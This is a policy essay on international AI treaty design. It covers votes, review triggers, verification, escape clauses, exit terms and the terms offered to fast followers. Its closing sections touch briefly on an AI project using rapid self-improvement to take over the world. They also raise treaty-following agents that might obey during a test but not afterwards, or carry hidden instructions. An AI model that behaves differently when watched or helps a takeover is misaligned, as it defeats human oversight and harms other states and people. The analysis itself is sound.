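Under the fixed calendar, the partner would do better on its own from the end of the second year, when the founder is still three months ahead. The review comes three years later. Until then, the votes reflect a twelve-month lead, although the actual lead is under two weeks by the fifth year.

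Yearly recalculation keeps the partner in the agreement throughout, but the founder loses 10 at the first update. By Powell's reasoning, a loss this large and early might tempt the founder to act before it happens. The cap halves this loss, and the partner still always gets more than it could get alone.

Recalculating the votes has less effect than recalculating the benefits. In the fifth year the founder still has 50.6 percent of the votes, enough to win every simple-majority decision in a two-member agreement. If decisions required two thirds of the votes, the founder would lose sole control at the first update.

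The third option is a review that starts when the measured lead falls below a threshold. With a threshold of six months, talks would open after one year, and the members would have another year before the partner gained by leaving. If the measurement could be wrong by two months either way, talks would open between month 7 and month 19, which is still in time. With a threshold of three months and the same error, they might not open until month 43, long after the partner would gain by leaving. Drafters should set the threshold high, because missing a needed review can lose the treaty, while an unneeded one wastes only a meeting. Since Intelsat's renegotiation took 27 months, they should also let a provisional formula apply while the talks continue.

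### What members would have to verify

All three options need inspectors to check that members obey the training limits, which Scher and colleagues would do mainly by tracking chips. A fixed calendar needs little more, because members can bargain at the review without agreeing on who is ahead. Yearly recalculation also requires annual tests of each member's best models, including unreleased ones. A threshold requires frequent tests, using a method that members agree on in writing before anyone knows whom it will favor.

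The British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests how hard this would be. Although the two governments are allies and the model was about to become public, the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests they could run, and their overall hacking score rests on a single set of 41 tasks. A rival's secret model would be much harder to test. Inspectors might bring questions the owner hasn't seen to its data center and take away only the scores.

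In this scenario both sides want high scores, the founder to delay the review and the partner to trigger it, so the main danger is that they train on the test questions. If a high score also brought higher dues or more inspections, each side would have some reason to hide its abilities instead.

A lead can also shrink without any new chips. AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and notes that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project. An inspector who counted chips by country would see no change. A merger of large AI projects within a country should therefore also trigger a review.

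Some preparation could begin without a treaty. IFP, a Washington policy institute, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

### Fixed limits with adjustable shares

An ordinary expiry date would be dangerous in this scenario. If the treaty ended after five years, both states would be free to start unlimited training when they were eleven days apart. Neither could be sure which was ahead, and a single training run might decide who led.

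Drafters can avoid this by dividing the treaty into two parts. The core limits on training, and the inspections that enforce them, would have no end date. Votes, dues and shares of the benefits would expire or adjust, and if members could not agree on new ones, a formula written at the start would apply. The rising state could then press for a better share without threatening to lift the limits. Because it would give up some leverage, the formula has to move in its favor automatically as it catches up.

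The limits would still affect the balance of power. A cap at the founder's present level stops the founder but lets the partner catch up. A twelve-month lead could then disappear in about a year, or more slowly if the partner had relied on copying new American models. The cap therefore partly causes the power shift that the treaty has to survive, and the founder will know this when it signs.

A good argument for making everything rigid instead is that each renegotiation is an opportunity to weaken the limits. A rising state might, for example, offer to accept fewer votes in return for a looser cap. If recalculated votes could change the cap, separating the votes from the cap would achieve nothing. Loosening a core limit should therefore require the consent of every major AI power, whatever its share of the votes, while a smaller majority could tighten one, much as under the Montreal Protocol.

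The drawback is that votes are worth less to a rising state if they don't cover the most important decision. But full rigidity would have failed in the scenario after two years, unless the partner valued the limits themselves enough to stay for 30 years. A government that seriously feared losing control of AI might value them that much, but one that saw the treaty mainly as a limit on its own progress would not.

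### Suspending a limit on training

A country that suspends a tariff concession can restore it later, but if it suspends a limit on AI training, it will still have any model it trained in the meantime after it restores the limit.

The penalty for using an escape clause is far too low if it only matches one year's gain, because a model trained during a one-year suspension can benefit its owner long afterward. Normally a new model would soon be out of date, but the agreement's limits on everyone else would keep it valuable. Suppose the model brings its owner 10 units of benefit a year permanently, and states value each year at 80 percent of the one before. The model is then worth 50 units at the outset, five times a penalty based on a single year's gain.

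Private companies can also take irreversible steps faster than governments can consult each other. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would voluntarily wait two weeks before publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model's release. Once weights are public, anyone can copy them, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that removing a model's safeguards can take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A treaty that gave members thirty days to object would be too slow to help. Each government would need the power to forbid publication in advance, and would have to answer to the others for what its companies did.

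An escape clause could still let a member temporarily suspend obligations whose lapse would do no lasting harm, such as dues, reporting deadlines and perhaps some limits on how it uses existing models, but training past the cap should require a joint decision.

### Votes that do not reward a race

Basing votes on computing power would reward members for building more of it. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, but chips are a poor guide to capability. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The United States would therefore get about seven times as many votes as China, which is a few months behind it in capability. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so any member that paused construction would quickly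 lose votes.

Votes based on what members contribute to the treaty would avoid this. Access for inspectors is an especially suitable condition for voting, because it is easier to establish whether inspectors got into a building than whether a member complied with the training limits. A member that refused entry could automatically lose its vote until the visit took place.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, prefer fixed voting weights. They argue that advanced AI might let a country expand its population very quickly, even with digital citizens, and that if votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control. They accept that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time, and pair the weights with an arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years.

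Their warning applies to any quantity that a state can manufacture. A country that AI had made immensely rich could also buy votes through contributions. A cap on the votes that any member can earn would prevent this without freezing the original distribution of votes.

### Terms for a fast follower

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy that some observers attribute to China. China would accept a lag of one or two years in models, narrow it with smuggled chips and borrowed technology, and spend about ten years catching up in chipmaking. Meanwhile it would use its strength in applying AI. Such a follower gets much of the benefit of the leader's work at low cost, so an agreement's entry terms have to offer it more than it would gain by staying out.

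How much more the partner must be offered depends on the disputed question of how much of its progress comes from copying. In the scenario, the partner could get 25 alone after one year. If 10 of this came from copying new American models, a treaty that stopped those models would reduce what it could get alone to 15, and its original share of 30 would again be generous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, the partner could still get nearly 25 by staying out, and more every year, so it would need a better offer.

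An offer to the follower could include chips for supervised use, access to tested models and a published process for gaining a larger say. The follower would also want assurance that the leader won't use its advantage to coerce it, which is probably harder to provide than money. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that states outside a leading AI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or even attack its facilities, and they recommend large benefits and credible security assurances for outsiders too.

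### Leaving on the same terms as everyone else

The founder's departure is most dangerous early, when the founder has the best models and the most chips. A founder drafting exit rules will be tempted to exempt itself or to write duties that can be enforced only against weaker members. The same rules should therefore apply to every member above a given number of chips, and a member that gives notice of withdrawal should lose its vote on its own exit terms.

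The notice period matters more when leads are short. If the founder is six months ahead and must stay under the cap for twelve months after giving notice, its partner has time to reach the cap before the founder can exceed it. With four months' notice, the founder would keep part of its lead. A long notice period cannot remove an advantage in chips, so the founder would pull ahead again if it kept most of the world's supply. Exit duties therefore need to cover chips. Rules requiring a state to delete model weights would be much harder to check, because copies are easy to hide.

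No text can force a nuclear power to obey these rules. But a founder has more reason to accept them while it is unsure how long it will lead, because the same rules would restrain a partner that later overtook it.

### Whether a lead might be permanent

All of this assumes that the leader's advantage shrinks, but MacAskill and Hadshar describe how it might not. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If AI then improved itself quickly enough, the project could soon automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and prevent them from developing comparable systems, which would make it a world government in practice. They write that this depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how much it relies on outside suppliers. Other countries might still stop the project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

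If they are right, there would be no later power shift for a treaty to survive. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend interim rules with a set date for renegotiation, but a project that dominated the world could ignore the date. To prevent that, the other members would need some physical control over the chips or the models before the project's advantage became decisive.

Experience since 2023 has given this argument little support, because no American lead has lasted much more than a year. But people still did most AI research in that period, and the pattern might not hold if AI speeds up the research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants democracies to lock in a large lead by 2028 through tighter chip controls and action against copying. It also warns that the opportunity may not last long, so even a company that favors locking in a lead does not treat the lead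 as secure.

A lead measured in months can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. If the founder's lead in months halved every year but AI progress doubled in speed, its models would remain just as far ahead in capability. A threshold should therefore use points on a capability index rather than months. Under such a rule, the review in the scenario would rightly not begin, because the partner would not have caught up.

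No voting rule, review or other clause can hold an agreement together if one member's advantage grows large enough. In the earlier example, if the founder could get 90 alone and its partner 15, they would need 105 to satisfy both but could produce only 100 together. Adjustable terms, unlike a fixed split, can survive a shift larger than the surplus, but they cannot survive the loss of the surplus itself. A state would probably have to break the core limits to gain that kind of advantage, so this is mostly a reason to detect violations early.

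### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

In the commitment problem, a declining state acts early because it cannot trust a rising state's promises about later years. To address this, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that carry out instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. If a state's trade, administration and armed forces depended on such agents, it could break the treaty only by replacing them or working around them, which would take time and might be visible.

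According to the article, this should help with three obstacles to AI agreements. States dislike intrusive monitoring, and checking how an agent is built might reveal less than constantly observing what it does. A leading state could promise more credibly to share future benefits. And the agents would not exploit loopholes on their government's behalf.

The proposal moves the problem of trust without removing it. A government that trains its own agents could train a second, unrestricted set in secret, so inspectors would still have to know about its large data centers. An agent might obey the treaty during a test but not afterwards. If the founder supplied the agents, its partners would worry about hidden instructions. The article also does not address agents deployed by private actors, although private companies build the most capable systems.

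Agents would also have to interpret vague terms. If two agents read a clause differently, each could refuse to cooperate even though both governments believed they were complying. The article discusses having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or setting up special arbitration bodies to settle disputes.

Faithful agents could also make bad terms harder to escape. In the scenario, the partner would do better alone after two years. If its agents refused to stop carrying out a bargain that gave it only 30, it might be trapped in the treaty. A government that foresaw this would not sign or would keep its agents out. The agents would therefore need to recognize a lawful withdrawal and follow amended terms, and the members would have to decide who certifies the current text. A founder that alone controlled certification could keep everyone's agents following the old text.
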